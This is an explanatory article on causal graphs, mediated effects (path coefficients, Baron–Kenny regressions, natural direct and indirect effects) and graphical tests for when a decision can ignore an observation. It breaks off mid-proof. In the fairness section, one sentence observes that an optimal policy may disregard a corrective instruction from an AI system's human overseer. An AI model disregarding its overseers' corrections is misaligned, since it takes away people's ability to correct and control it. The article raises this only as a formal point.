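# Mediated causal effects, and when a decision can ignore what lies upstream of it

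## Causal graphs, interventions and decision rules

Causal inference is the study of what would happen to one quantity if someone changed another. Much of it uses causal graphs, which are diagrams of variables where an arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B. The biologist Sewall Wright published an early version, the path diagram, in 1921.

A causal graph shows the routes by which a cause reaches an outcome. A course may raise people's wages because they learn skills or because employers like the certificate. Skill and certificate are then mediators, meaning variables on a causal path (a route along arrows that all point the same way) from the course to the wage, and one can ask how much of the rise comes through each. The same graph can also help with decisions. Someone who sets a variable, such as a doctor choosing a treatment, usually has a lot of earlier information, some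 of which may not affect which choice is best. Sometimes the graph alone shows what the doctor can ignore.

### From equations to arrows

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its first example. Three equations describe it:

- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other variables are 0 or 1. The grill's causal graph has an arrow into each left-hand variable from every variable on the right of its equation. The graph has no cycles, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. It contains less information than the equations. For example, it shows that the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, but not that the two are multiplied.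 Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the model. Without the flame in the model, the gas level would be a direct cause of how well the meat cooks.

Few systems are as orderly as a grill, so the general version adds noise. A structural causal model gives each variable a function of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and of a noise term that stands for everything the model omits. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a job-training programme as their example. Let L be a person's education and motivation, A whether they enrol, and Y whether they find work:

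- L = f₁(ε₁)
- A = f₂(L, ε₂)
- Y = f₃(L, A, ε₃)

The functions can have any form, but it matters a great deal whether the noise terms ε are independent of one another. If family money influences both enrolment and employment but isn't recorded, then ε₂ and ε₃ are dependent, and the graph needs a double-headed arrow between A and Y to mark the hidden common cause. Wang and colleagues warn that authors use "structural causal model" whether or not the model assumes independent noise, so the definition is worth checking before relying on a theorem.

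A causal graph encodes its assumptions in its missing arrows. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) points out that an arrow only permits one variable to depend on another, while a missing arrow rules the dependence out. Adding an arrow therefore weakens the graph's assumptions.

### Setting a variable

To intervene on a variable is to override whatever normally sets it and leave the rest of the system alone. Suppose the grill has its gas connected, the knob on high, the igniter pressed and meat on top, so the meat comes out well done. Now someone fixes the flame at low by other means (the encyclopedia's example is kerosene and a match). In the model, "flame = 1" replaces the equation for the flame. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because changing a variable can affect only what lies downstream of it. On the graph, the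 intervention cuts every arrow into the flame. The usual notation for this is do(flame = 1).

All this assumes that the intervention leaves the other equations unchanged. Wang and colleagues note that it may not, because giving people a treatment can change how they behave or how they report the outcome, and the function for Y then differs from the one that generated the data.

Observing a variable's value and setting it give different answers in general. The University of Oxford's *Causal Inference* lecture notes give a made-up example of 64 people, half of them women, in which sex affects both smoking and lung damage. Of the 24 women who don't smoke, 3 have lung damage; of the 8 men who don't smoke, 2 do. If nobody smoked, the group would still be half women, so the expected rate of lung damage would be ½ × 3/24 + ½ × 2/8 = 3/16, or 12 cases. The observed rate among non-smokers is 5 in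 32, which would suggest only 10 cases in the whole group, because non-smokers are mostly women, who have less damage anyway.

A mechanism can be replaced by a constant or, more generally, by a decision rule, which is a function from what someone observes to the value they set. The rule may include a coin toss, and a randomised trial is a rule with a coin toss and no observations. On the graph, a decision rule for X replaces the existing arrows into X with an arrow from each observation that the rule may use. A policy is a set of decision rules, one for each variable that someone sets.

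Bareinboim and colleagues use the example of a clinic to show how far the results of a new decision rule can differ from those of the old one. Patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The physicians give treatment 0 to everyone aged 0.8 or over and treatment 1 to the rest. Under treatment 0, a patient recovers if their age is below 0.4; under treatment 1, the cut-off is lower by some amount, say 0.1. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, since only the oldest patients get it, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. The records therefore favour treatment 1, even though 40% of patients would recover if everybody got treatment 0 and only 30% if everybody got treatment 1.

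### Open and blocked paths

Arrows in a causal graph show the direction of causation, but information passes along them both ways, so smoke is evidence of fire. Whether an observation at one end of a path gives information about an outcome at the other depends on what is already known, and three patterns cover every case.

In a chain, A → M → B, the middle variable M passes A's influence on to B. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) gives the example of exercise lowering cholesterol, which in turn reduces the risk of a heart attack. A person's exercise habits help predict their risk through this path, but once their cholesterol is measured, the habits add no further information along it. Exercise may still protect the heart in other ways.

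In a fork, A ← M → B, the middle variable causes both ends. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* in which people with more bookshelves have healthier gums, because wealth and education bring both books and dental care. Buying a bookshelf would not improve anyone's gums, but the number of bookshelves a person owns is still evidence about their gums until one knows their socioeconomic position.

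A collider, A → M ← B, works the other way round. The two causes can be unrelated, but knowing their common effect M links them. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people mostly got tested because they either worked in health care or were severely ill. Glymour recounts that, among people tested, health workers therefore had fewer severe cases than others, as if the job protected them. Knowing a later consequence of M also links A and B.

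In general, a path between two variables is open, given a set C of known variables, if every collider on it is in C or has a descendant in C, and no other variable on it is in C. Otherwise C blocks the path. If C blocks every path between A and B, then C d-separates them (the d is for "directional"). Bareinboim and colleagues cite a theorem from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: if C d-separates A and B, the two are independent given C in every distribution that fits the graph, and if it does not, they are dependent given C in at least one such distribution. Dependence is not guaranteed in all of them because two routes from A to B may cancel exactly, which no graph can rule out.

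An open path need not be causal. Bookshelves and gums have no causal path between them in either direction, yet observing one gives information about the other. So the fact that a variable doesn't affect the outcome is not a sufficient reason to ignore it, though it is easy to mistake for one.

### What an observation is worth

Suppose someone sets X to maximize the expected value of an outcome Y, the objective. The value of information of an observation Z is the highest expected Y they can reach with a rule that may use Z, minus the highest they can reach with a rule that may not. It is never negative, because a rule that may use Z can also ignore it. Z is material for the decision if this value is positive and immaterial if it is zero.

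Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, open with two graphs that differ by a single arrow. The first is the chain Z → X → Y, with independent noise. A rule picks x with some probability π(x | z) when the observation is z, and since Y depends only on X and its own noise,

E[Y] = Σ P(z) π(x | z) E[Y | do(X = x)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of z and x. This is a weighted average of the numbers E[Y | do(X = x)], and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. So one may find the x with the largest expected outcome and choose it every time, whatever Z turns out to be. In the language of paths, X blocks the only path from Z to Y. Z is immaterial in every decision problem with this graph, whatever the functions and the noise. (If two values of X tie for best, a rule that switches between them according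 to Z does equally well. The result is that some best rule ignores Z, which is less than saying that all of them do.)

The second graph adds the arrow Z → Y. Let Z be a fair coin, and let Y be 1 if X matches Z and 0 if not. If the decision-maker sees Z before choosing X, the rule "X = Z" always matches, so the expected outcome is 1. Without seeing Z, a decision-maker who chooses heads with probability p matches with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ for any p. The value of information is therefore 1 − ½ = ½.

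The extra arrow makes this possible but does not guarantee it. The clinic has the same graph, with age in place of Z. Age influences treatment under the physicians' old rule and also influences recovery directly. But treatment 0 does at least as well as treatment 1 at every age, so a doctor cures 40% of patients with or without knowing their age. A graph alone is sometimes enough to prove that an observation is immaterial, but showing that it is material also requires the numbers.

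Z can also matter to a decision when it has no arrow to Y, if the two share a cause. A barometer reading doesn't affect the rain, but someone deciding whether to take an umbrella should still check it, because air pressure affects both the reading and the weather. As in the first graph, the only causal path from the reading to a wet coat runs through the umbrella. The reading is useful because a fork at air pressure also connects it to the wet coat through the rain.

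Ignoring immaterial observations makes the search for a good policy smaller. In the first graph, with every variable binary, there are four deterministic rules from Z to X but only two constant choices of X. A yes-or-no decision with five binary observations has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, deterministic rules, and dropping one immaterial observation leaves 65,536. The dropped observation also no longer needs to be measured for that decision. If a blood test is immaterial to a prescription, the clinic can stop ordering it for that purpose.

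Fairness is another reason. Carey and colleagues imagine a recruiter who sees a candidate's gender (Z), decides whether to recruit them (X), and wants them hired (Y). If gender affects hiring only through the recruiter's decision, as in the first graph, the recruiter can choose optimally without treating men and women differently. If gender also affects hiring directly, the best rule may discriminate. Gender is material when the best choice for a man differs from the best choice for a woman, for instance because recruiting is costly and worthwhile for only one of them. Carey and colleagues write that gender is material whenever it correlates with hiring given the recruiter's decision, which is slightly too strong. If recruiting raises the chance of a job for both men and women, the best rule is to recruit everyone, however biased the employer. Immateriality can also be undesirable. If Z in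 the first graph is a corrective instruction from an AI system's human overseer, some optimal policy disregards it.

Two questions about the middle variable X are easy to confuse. The mediation question keeps the mechanism that normally sets X and concerns how much of the effect of Z on Y passes through X. (A precise version needs nested counterfactuals, which combine the outcome under one setting of the cause with the mediator's value under another.) The decision question replaces that mechanism with a rule and concerns which observations the rule has to use. In the chain Z → X → Y, the whole effect passes through X, and a rule for X can ignore Z. In other cases, knowing whether Z affects Y doesn't settle whether the rule should use Z. A player who always matches the coin wins whichever way it lands, so the coin has no overall effect on the payoff, but seeing it still raises the player's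 expected payoff by ½. In the clinic example, age determines who recovers, but the best rule for choosing a treatment doesn't use it.

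## Effects through a mediator, 1921–2001

Sewall Wright's path diagrams came with a method for dividing an effect among its routes, but it worked only for linear systems. A definition that works for any system came seventy years later.

### Path coefficients

Wright wanted to know why guinea pigs differ in the pattern of their coats. Littermates share both parents and an environment, so their resemblance could come from either or both. A correlation, Wright wrote in 1921, gives "merely the resultant of all connecting paths of influence". Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, explains how Wright separated the contributions of these paths. Each arrow in a causal diagram has a path coefficient, which measures how strongly the cause influences the effect, with both measured in standard deviations. Multiplying the coefficients along each path that connects two variables, then adding the products,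 gives their correlation.

Let h be the coefficient from an animal's genes to its coat and e the coefficient from the litter's environment. The path through two littermates' shared environment contributes e² to the correlation between their coats. Two more paths run through the parents, and each contributes h² times a factor that Wright could calculate from Mendel's laws. Wright set the sums of such contributions equal to the observed correlations and solved for the unknowns. In a randomly mating stock, heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation in coats and irregularities of development for 57.5%, leaving 0.3% for the litter's environment.

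The paths between littermates are forks, since one guinea pig's coat has no influence on another's. For the effect of A on Y, only the causal paths count, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose A has an effect on Y both directly and through a mediator M:

- M = 0.5A + ε₁
- Y = 0.3A + 0.4M + ε₂

Raising A by one unit raises M by 0.5, which raises Y by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The direct arrow from A to Y adds 0.3, so the total effect is 0.5.

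This works because the equations are linear and have no interaction, so a unit of A adds 0.3 directly whatever the value of M. Wright also had to know the diagram beforehand, because correlations alone do not determine which way the arrows point.

### Regression with and without the mediator

Social scientists rediscovered path analysis in the 1960s. The best-known recipe for finding a mediator comes from two psychologists, Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*. It takes three regressions:

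1. M on A
2. Y on A
3. Y on A and M together

In Baron and Kenny's test, M counts as a mediator if A predicts M, A significantly predicts Y when M is left out of the regression, and M predicts Y but A no longer significantly does when both are included. They considered mediation most convincing when A's coefficient in the regression with both is zero, but thought a reduced, nonzero coefficient was a more realistic goal in psychology, where most things have several causes.

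In the linear example, with independent noise, the recipe gives the right answer. Regressing M on A gives a slope of 0.5, and regressing Y on A also gives 0.5. When M is added to the regression of Y on A, A's coefficient falls to 0.3 and M's is 0.4. The fall of 0.2 equals the product 0.5 × 0.4.

Testing for mediation by regression can miss a mediator when two paths cancel. Pearl (2001) retells an old example in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, in which a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. If the two effects balanced, a regression of thrombosis on pill use would show no relation, and the search for a mediator would stop there.

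An unmeasured common cause of the mediator and the outcome does more damage. Pearl, in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014), uses the example of an educational programme (A), the homework students do (M) and their exam score (Y). Keep the coefficients from above, but let motivation, U, raise both homework and the score:

- M = 0.5A + U
- Y = 0.3A + 0.4M + 0.6U + ε

Since U = M − 0.5A, the second equation becomes Y = 0.3A + 0.4M + 0.6M − 0.3A + ε, which simplifies to Y = M + ε. The third regression therefore gives homework a coefficient of 1 and the programme a coefficient of 0. By Baron and Kenny's standard, this evidence for mediation is about as strong as it can be. The whole effect of 0.5 appears to go through homework, although only 0.2 of it does.

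Assigning students to the programme at random would not help, because motivation is already unrelated to enrolment in this example. The problem comes from putting M in the regression, which compares students who happened to do the same amount of homework rather than fixing how much each student does. Among students who did the same amount, those outside the programme are more motivated. (M is a collider on the path A → M ← U → Y, so conditioning on M opens the path.) Pearl notes that the fall in A's coefficient always equals the product of the other two in these regressions, whether or not the estimates are right, so their agreement is not a useful check. Kenny had written about such common causes with Charles Judd in 1981, but the 1986 paper left the point out, and so did most psychologists who followed it.

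Wright had run into a similar problem decades earlier, in *Statistical Methods in Biology* (1931). He used data from the psychologist Barbara Burks on about 200 children adopted in infancy and about 100 living with their own parents. A regression of the child's IQ on the parents' IQ and the quality of the home gave the home a coefficient of 0.35 among the adopted children and −0.13 among the others. It is hard to believe that good homes help adopted children and harm other children. Among children living with their own parents, heredity also connects the home to the child's IQ, by a route that the regression leaves out. Wright wrote of the two coefficients that "we have no right to put any biological interpretation on them".

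Interaction is a different kind of problem, which even perfect data would not solve. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, since the drug causes headaches, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The patient recovers with the drug and stays ill without it. All of the recovery came through the aspirin in the sense that the drug would have failed without it, but the aspirin would presumably have failed without the drug too. No pair of numbers on the arrows can represent this, and the three regressions have no term for it. One could add the product A × M to the third regression, but it would still be unclear whether its coefficient belongs to the direct effect or the mediated one.

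### Controlled and natural effects

The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland solved this problem in 1992 by defining the effects without reference to any regression before asking how to estimate them. Pearl gave the definitions their usual names in 2001.

Write M(a) for the value a person's mediator would take if someone set A to a, and Y(a, m) for the outcome if someone set A to a and M to m. One can then put the first inside the second. Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome a person would have with A set to 1 and the mediator at the value it would have had under A = 0. This is a nested counterfactual. For a change from A = 0 to A = 1, the effects are:

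- total effect: TE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]
- controlled direct effect: CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]
- natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]
- natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The drug's controlled direct effect is the difference it makes when everyone takes the same dose of aspirin, and it is defined separately for each dose. The natural direct effect is the difference the drug makes when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is the change in outcome when nobody gets the drug but each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

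Which effect to use depends on the decision. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during the treatment needs the controlled effect at different doses. A manufacturer who could remove the headaches it causes needs the natural direct effect, because patients would still take varying amounts of aspirin for headaches with other causes. Pearl's other main example is discrimination in hiring, where A is the applicant's sex, M is qualifications, and the change is from male to female. The natural direct effect is how much the hiring of men would change if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is how much it would change if men had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men. Blind hiring might help a lot if the direct effect is large, while education may be the better place to start if the indirect effect is large.

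There is no controlled indirect effect. Fixing M stops A from affecting Y through M, but if A also has a direct arrow to Y, no variable in the model can be fixed to block that arrow.

In the linear example, these definitions give Wright's numbers. The controlled and natural direct effects are both 0.3, and the natural indirect effect is 0.2, so the natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect of 0.5. This remains true when motivation affects both homework and the score, because the effects are defined by what interventions would do, not by regression coefficients.

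With interaction, the natural effects need not add up to the total. The patient who needs both drug and aspirin has a total effect of 1 (recovery instead of illness), yet both natural effects are 0, provided that aspirin alone does nothing. To get a sum that always works, one has to switch A and M in sequence:

TE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The last term is the natural direct effect. The other term is an indirect effect that holds A at 1, whereas the natural indirect effect holds A at 0. Robins and Greenland called the version at 1 the total indirect effect and the version at 0 the pure indirect effect. Later usage is inconsistent. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) uses "natural indirect effect" for the version at 1, so two papers can correctly report different natural indirect effects from the same data.

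### The mediation formula

Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)). Observing a person's mediator under A = 0 requires setting A to 0, which rules out observing that person's outcome under A = 1 in the same circumstances. Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that even a crossover trial, where each person gets both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. According to Pearl, this discouraged researchers from studying natural effects for nine years.

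What revived them was a formula that gives the average of Y(1, M(0)) from ordinary data, under assumptions. The derivation takes three lines:

1. E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] P(M(0) = m)
2. = Σₘ E[Y(1, m)] P(M(0) = m)
3. = Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m] P(M = m | A = 0)

Line 1 sorts people by the mediator they would have under A = 0 and averages over the groups. Line 2 drops the condition M(0) = m. Line 3 replaces both counterfactual quantities with ones that anyone can estimate from records of A, M and Y. Subtracting the average of Y(0) from this gives the natural direct effect, and the same steps with 0 and 1 exchanged give the natural indirect effect:

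- NDE = Σₘ {E[Y | A = 1, M = m] − E[Y | A = 0, M = m]} P(M = m | A = 0)
- NIE = Σₘ E[Y | A = 0, M = m] {P(M = m | A = 1) − P(M = m | A = 0)}

Together these are the mediation formula. The natural direct effect averages the controlled direct effects, weighting each by how common its value of M is under A = 0. The natural indirect effect is the counterpart of Wright's product, with one factor for how A changes M and another for how Y varies with M.

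The derivation relies on five assumptions:

- **Consistency.** Someone who actually has A = a and M = m has the outcome Y(a, m), and someone who actually has A = a has the mediator M(a). This could fail if, say, homework done under orders teaches less than homework done by choice.
- **No unmeasured common cause of A and M, or of A and Y.** Line 3 needs this, and randomising A guarantees it.
- **No unmeasured common cause of M and Y.** Line 3 needs this as well, and randomising A does not guarantee it.
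- **Overlap.** Every value of M that occurs under A = 0 must also occur under A = 1, and the other way round for the indirect effect. Otherwise line 3 calls for an average over people who don't exist.
- **Cross-world independence.** Y(1, m) must be independent of M(0), which is what allows line 2 to drop the condition.

The last of these is unusual because it relates a person's outcome under one setting of A to the same person's mediator under another. It follows if the noise terms in the structural causal model are independent, because M(0) depends only on the noise in M's equation and Y(1, m) only on the noise in Y's. But Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, go through the same derivation and point out that line 3 needs only independences that an experiment could in principle check, whereas no experiment can check the one in line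 2. Some researchers therefore avoid natural effects.

Measured common causes are easier to deal with. If a set of variables W accounts for all of them, and none of these variables is an effect of A, one can apply the formula at each value of W and average the results over the population. Many authors use a single set W for every adjustment, which Pearl shows is stricter than necessary. In the homework example, family background might influence both enrolment and homework, and intelligence might influence both enrolment and the score. One can then adjust for background when estimating how the programme changes homework, and for intelligence when estimating how the programme and homework change the score. In some graphs, only separate adjustments work, because adjusting for both variables at once opens a path that adjusting for either alone would leave blocked.

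### A worked example

Let A be the educational programme again, M whether a student does more than three hours of homework a week, and Y whether the student passes the exam. Suppose that all the assumptions hold, and that 20% of students do this much homework without the programme and 70% with it. The pass rates (invented, like the other numbers) are:

| | Little homework (M = 0) | Much homework (M = 1) |
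|---|---|---|
| No programme (A = 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Programme (A = 1) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The controlled direct effect is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 if nobody does much homework and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 if everybody does. For the other effects, one needs four averages:

- E[Y(0, M(0))] = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14
- E[Y(1, M(1))] = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62
- E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32
- E[Y(0, M(1))] = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.24

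The total effect is 0.62 − 0.14 = 0.48. The natural direct effect is 0.32 − 0.14 = 0.18, and the natural indirect effect is 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10. These add up to 0.28, which leaves 0.20 for the interaction. The interaction can also be calculated as 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, because homework increases the programme's direct effect by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the programme raises the share of students who do the homework by 50 percentage points.

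There are two correct answers to how much of the programme's effect is due to homework. If the school dropped the programme and got students to do the same extra homework by some cheaper means, the pass rate would rise by 0.10, about a fifth of what the programme achieves. If the school kept the programme but it no longer led to more homework, the gain would shrink from 0.48 to 0.18, so about five eighths of the effect depends on homework. The answers differ by 0.20, the part of the effect that requires both the programme and the extra homework. Any single figure for "the proportion mediated" therefore depends on how much of that 0.20 is counted as mediated.

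Baron and Kenny's regressions divide the programme's effect into mediated and direct parts differently depending on the share of students enrolled, even though the programme works the same way in each case. If half the students are in the programme, the regressions give a mediated effect of about 0.21 and a direct effect of about 0.27. If one student in ten is, they give about 0.13 and 0.35. The split changes because the regression without a product term averages the effect of homework over students in and out of the programme, and that average depends on the sizes of the two groups.

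### Full mediation

If every causal path from A to Y passes through M, setting M breaks them all, so Y(1, m) = Y(0, m) for every person and every m. The controlled direct effect is therefore zero at every value of M, the natural direct effect is also zero, and the natural indirect effect equals the total effect. These results do not require linear equations or independent noise.

The reverse inference, from a zero direct effect to the absence of a direct path, is much less safe. The patient who needs both drug and aspirin has a natural direct effect of zero, even though the drug acts directly whenever aspirin is present. An average direct effect can also be zero because the cause helps some people and harms others. And a coefficient may be "no longer significant" only because the sample was small.

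Wright made an early attempt at such an inference with adoption data. Among the adopted children, the child's IQ had a correlation of 0.29 with the quality of the home and 0.23 with the adoptive parents' IQ. If the parents' IQ is related to the child's only through the home, then 0.23 should equal 0.29 times the correlation between parents' IQ and home, which would have to be 0.79. Burks had not calculated that correlation for the adoptive families, but it was 0.86 among the other families, and Wright concluded that the parents had no influence except through the home as measured. The two values are close, but with only 200 children each of these correlations could easily be off by 0.1, so a modest direct influence is still possible.

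Even under full mediation, A can still carry information about Y once M is known. Suppose the programme in the homework example has no direct effect and works only through homework, so that Y = 0.4M + 0.6U + ε, with M = 0.5A + U as before. Substituting for U gives Y = M − 0.3A + ε, so of two students who do the same amount of homework, the one in the programme has an expected score 0.3 lower. The other student did the work without being pushed, which is a sign of motivation. If a teacher who knows nothing of the students' motivation decides how much homework each one does, this difference disappears, because the amount of homework is then no longer evidence of motivation.

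## When a single decision can ignore an observation, 1964–2021

A teacher who sets each student's homework could consider many facts, such as whether the student is in the programme or how they did last year. Research on which facts a decision needs began in the 1960s, separately from research on mediation. For a single decision, it led to a test that uses only the graph and rules out as many observations as any such test can.

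### Blackwell's principle

The statistician David Blackwell answered a simple version of the question in 1964. Someone sees two pieces of data, c and z, then takes an action x and receives an income that depends on c and x but not on z. If c and z come from a known probability distribution, there is no point in letting the action depend on z.

The income may also depend on some variable W that the decision-maker can't see, such as tomorrow's weather. The chapter *Introduction* in Mahajan's course notes (2023) gives the more general result, Blackwell's principle of irrelevant information. If W is independent of Z given C, then some best rule uses C alone.

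To prove this, let x*(c) be the action with the highest expected income given c. Any rule that uses both c and z picks an action for each pair of values. Given c, z provides no further information about W, so the chosen action's expected income is the same as it would be given c alone, and x*(c) does at least as well. This is true for every pair, so x* also does at least as well on average.

Z can be a good predictor by itself and still be irrelevant in this sense. A shop deciding how many umbrellas to stock for Saturday may have both Thursday's forecast and Friday's. If Friday's forecast already uses all the information in Thursday's, the shop can ignore Thursday's.

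Applying the principle requires knowing that W is independent of Z given C. This may be obvious with two forecasts, but it usually isn't with twenty variables.

### Influence diagrams

The decision analyst Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966 as a price. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh and Horvitz, 1996) describes it as the most a decision-maker would pay to learn Z before acting. For someone who cares only about the average monetary payoff, this price equals the difference between the best expected payoff with Z and the best without it. For someone who dislikes risk, the two generally differ, because paying for the information also changes how much a later loss would hurt.

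Howard and several colleagues developed influence diagrams in the late 1970s to describe decisions in a form that both people and computers could use. An influence diagram has ovals for uncertain quantities, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for objectives. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the decision-maker sees that variable before choosing.

The other arrows don't have to be causal. According to O'Reilly's *Appendix B*, an arrow between two uncertain events means that knowing about one is relevant to knowing about the other. Howard came to prefer the name "relevance diagram" for a diagram with only uncertain events. This weaker reading is enough to decide which observations to ignore, because the proofs use only the independences a graph implies. A causal graph implies the same independences, so the results apply to it too.

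Poh and Horvitz used such diagrams to compare the value of observations without using any numbers. If A d-separates B from the objective, and the decision affects neither A nor B, then seeing A is worth at least as much as seeing B. For example, to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, knowing the air pressure is worth at least as much as seeing a barometer reading. A person who knew the pressure could generate a random reading, with the same probabilities as a real barometer at that pressure, and follow whatever rule they would have used with a real reading.

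### Finding the requisite observations

The engineer Ross Shachter worked out a fast way of finding the observations that a decision might need. Shachter (1998), in *Bayes-Ball*, calls these the requisite observations. The algorithm sends an imaginary ball around the graph, starting from the objective. The decision-maker's observations and the decision itself count as known, and the ball ignores the arrows into the decision. It moves by two rules:

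- At an unknown variable, a ball from a parent goes on to all the children. A ball from a child goes to all the parents and all the children.
- At a known variable, a ball from a parent goes back to all the parents. A ball from a child stops.

(Shachter adds a rule for variables that are exact functions of their parents.) Every observation that the ball reaches is requisite.

Shachter's example is a decision that follows an experiment. In medical terms, a doctor might be choosing a treatment for a patient who may have an infection. Recovery depends on the infection and the treatment. The doctor knows the patient's earlier symptoms, which of two tests the laboratory used, and the test result. The symptoms depend on the infection, and the result depends on both the infection and the test used.

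The ball starts at recovery and goes to its two parents, the treatment and the infection. It stops at the treatment, which is known. The infection is unknown, so the ball goes on to the symptoms and the laboratory result. Since the result is known, the ball bounces back to the result's two parents, the infection and the type of test. All three observations are therefore requisite. The type of test influences recovery only through the doctor's choice, but the doctor still needs to know it, because a positive result from an unreliable test is weaker evidence of infection. If the doctor could observe the infection directly, the ball would stop there, and the doctor could ignore the other observations.

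The algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the graph and needs no probabilities. An analyst can therefore run it first and avoid estimating numbers that won't matter. In one example in Shachter's *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (1999), the decision-maker knows five variables by the last decision but needs only one.

### The test for one decision

Let X be the decision, Y the objective, C the list of observations and Z one of them. The arrows into X come only from C, because the decision rule has replaced whatever used to set X. There is a model with this graph in which Z is material if and only if:

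1. X has a causal path to Y, and
2. Z has an open path to Y given X and the rest of C.

The first condition concerns whether the decision can change the outcome, and the second whether Z adds any information about the outcome. *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams* (Shachter, 2016) distinguishes the two, using "responsiveness" for whether a decision affects another variable and "materiality" for whether an observation improves the decision.

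*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class and has read the reviews of a recent paper. The number of graduate students may be material because it influences attendance, which influences the test results. The lecturer can ignore the reviews because they have no open path to the test results.

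Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't know about it in advance. To find out whether this information could be worth having, one can add an arrow from illness to the decision and repeat the test. This works only for variables that the decision doesn't affect, since otherwise the new arrow would create a cycle.

Whether an observation can be material also depends on the other observations. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a university that tries to predict applicants' grades accurately from their gender and high school. In this imaginary population, race influences which school people attend, and the school influences their education. Gender has no influence on grades, so it is not material, but the school may be. Race would add nothing for a predictor that already uses the school, but it could become valuable if the university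 hid the school.

A predictor can ignore a variable and still be affected by it. Even if race isn't an input, applicants of different races can get different predictions, because race affects the school and the school affects the prediction.

### Why the test is safe

A test of this kind is sound if it never discards an observation that has value. Several people proved soundness between 1998 and 2001, and the argument is essentially Blackwell's.

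If X has no causal path to Y, every rule gives the same expected outcome, so no observation has any value. Suppose instead that X does have such a path, but that Z has no open path to Y given X and the other observations, C′. For a rule that picks x with probability π(x | z, c′), the expected outcome is

E[Y] = Σ P(z, c′) π(x | z, c′) E[Y | x, z, c′],

where the sum runs over all values of z, c′ and x. The factor P(z, c′) is the same for every rule, because a decision can't change what the decision-maker saw beforehand. By d-separation, E[Y | x, z, c′] = E[Y | x, c′]. For each c′, the best anyone can do is to pick the x that makes this number largest, and doing so doesn't require z.

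A randomized rule therefore does no better than the best deterministic rule. Lee and Bareinboim (2020), in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*, prove the same for policies with several decisions.

If two observations each fail the test, the decision-maker can safely drop both. The same isn't true of observations that merely have no value given everything else observed. Someone with two identical barometers loses nothing by getting rid of either one, but loses something by getting rid of both. Checking the value of each observation by itself isn't enough either. Shachter describes a contest in which a player wins a prize if two fair coins match. Seeing one coin gives no information about the prize, but seeing both shows whether the player wins.

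The graph test avoids both mistakes. Suppose there were an open path from Y to one of the dropped observations after the decision-maker had dropped them all. The part of the path from Y to the first dropped observation on it doesn't pass through any other dropped observation, so it would still be open if the decision-maker could see the others. But then the observation at its end would have passed the test.

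### Why no graph test can do better

A test is complete if it discards every observation that is worthless in all models with the given graph. To prove completeness, one must show that for any graph in which Z meets both conditions, there is a model with that graph in which Z has value.

Proving this takes more than the theory of d-separation, which shows only that if a path is open, Y depends on Z in some model. That dependence may not help in choosing an action, because Z might affect how widely Y varies without affecting its average, or might raise the average equally for every action. According to Everitt and colleagues, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen overlooked this gap in a proof they attempted in 1999. Everitt and colleagues gave what they believe is the first correct proof. Two other groups reached the result independently in 2020.

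The proof builds a model from a causal path from X to Y, called the control path, and the open path between Z and Y, called the information path. It sets all unneeded variables to constants, which any graph allows.

Suppose first that the information path has no colliders. Then it runs either down from Z to Y, or down from some variable V to both Z and Y. Let the variable at the top of the path, Z or V, be the result of a fair coin toss, and let each variable further along copy the one before it, so that Z and the last variable before Y both carry the result. Let the variables on the control path copy X in the same way, and let Y be 1 if its two incoming values match and 0 otherwise. A decision-maker who sees Z can set X = Z and always get 1. Without Z, the best expected outcome is ½, because none of the remaining observations depends on the coin. An observation in the middle of the path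 would have blocked it.

Colliders need an extra step. Take the information path

Z ← U₀ → W₁ ← U₁ → W₂ ← U₂ → Y,

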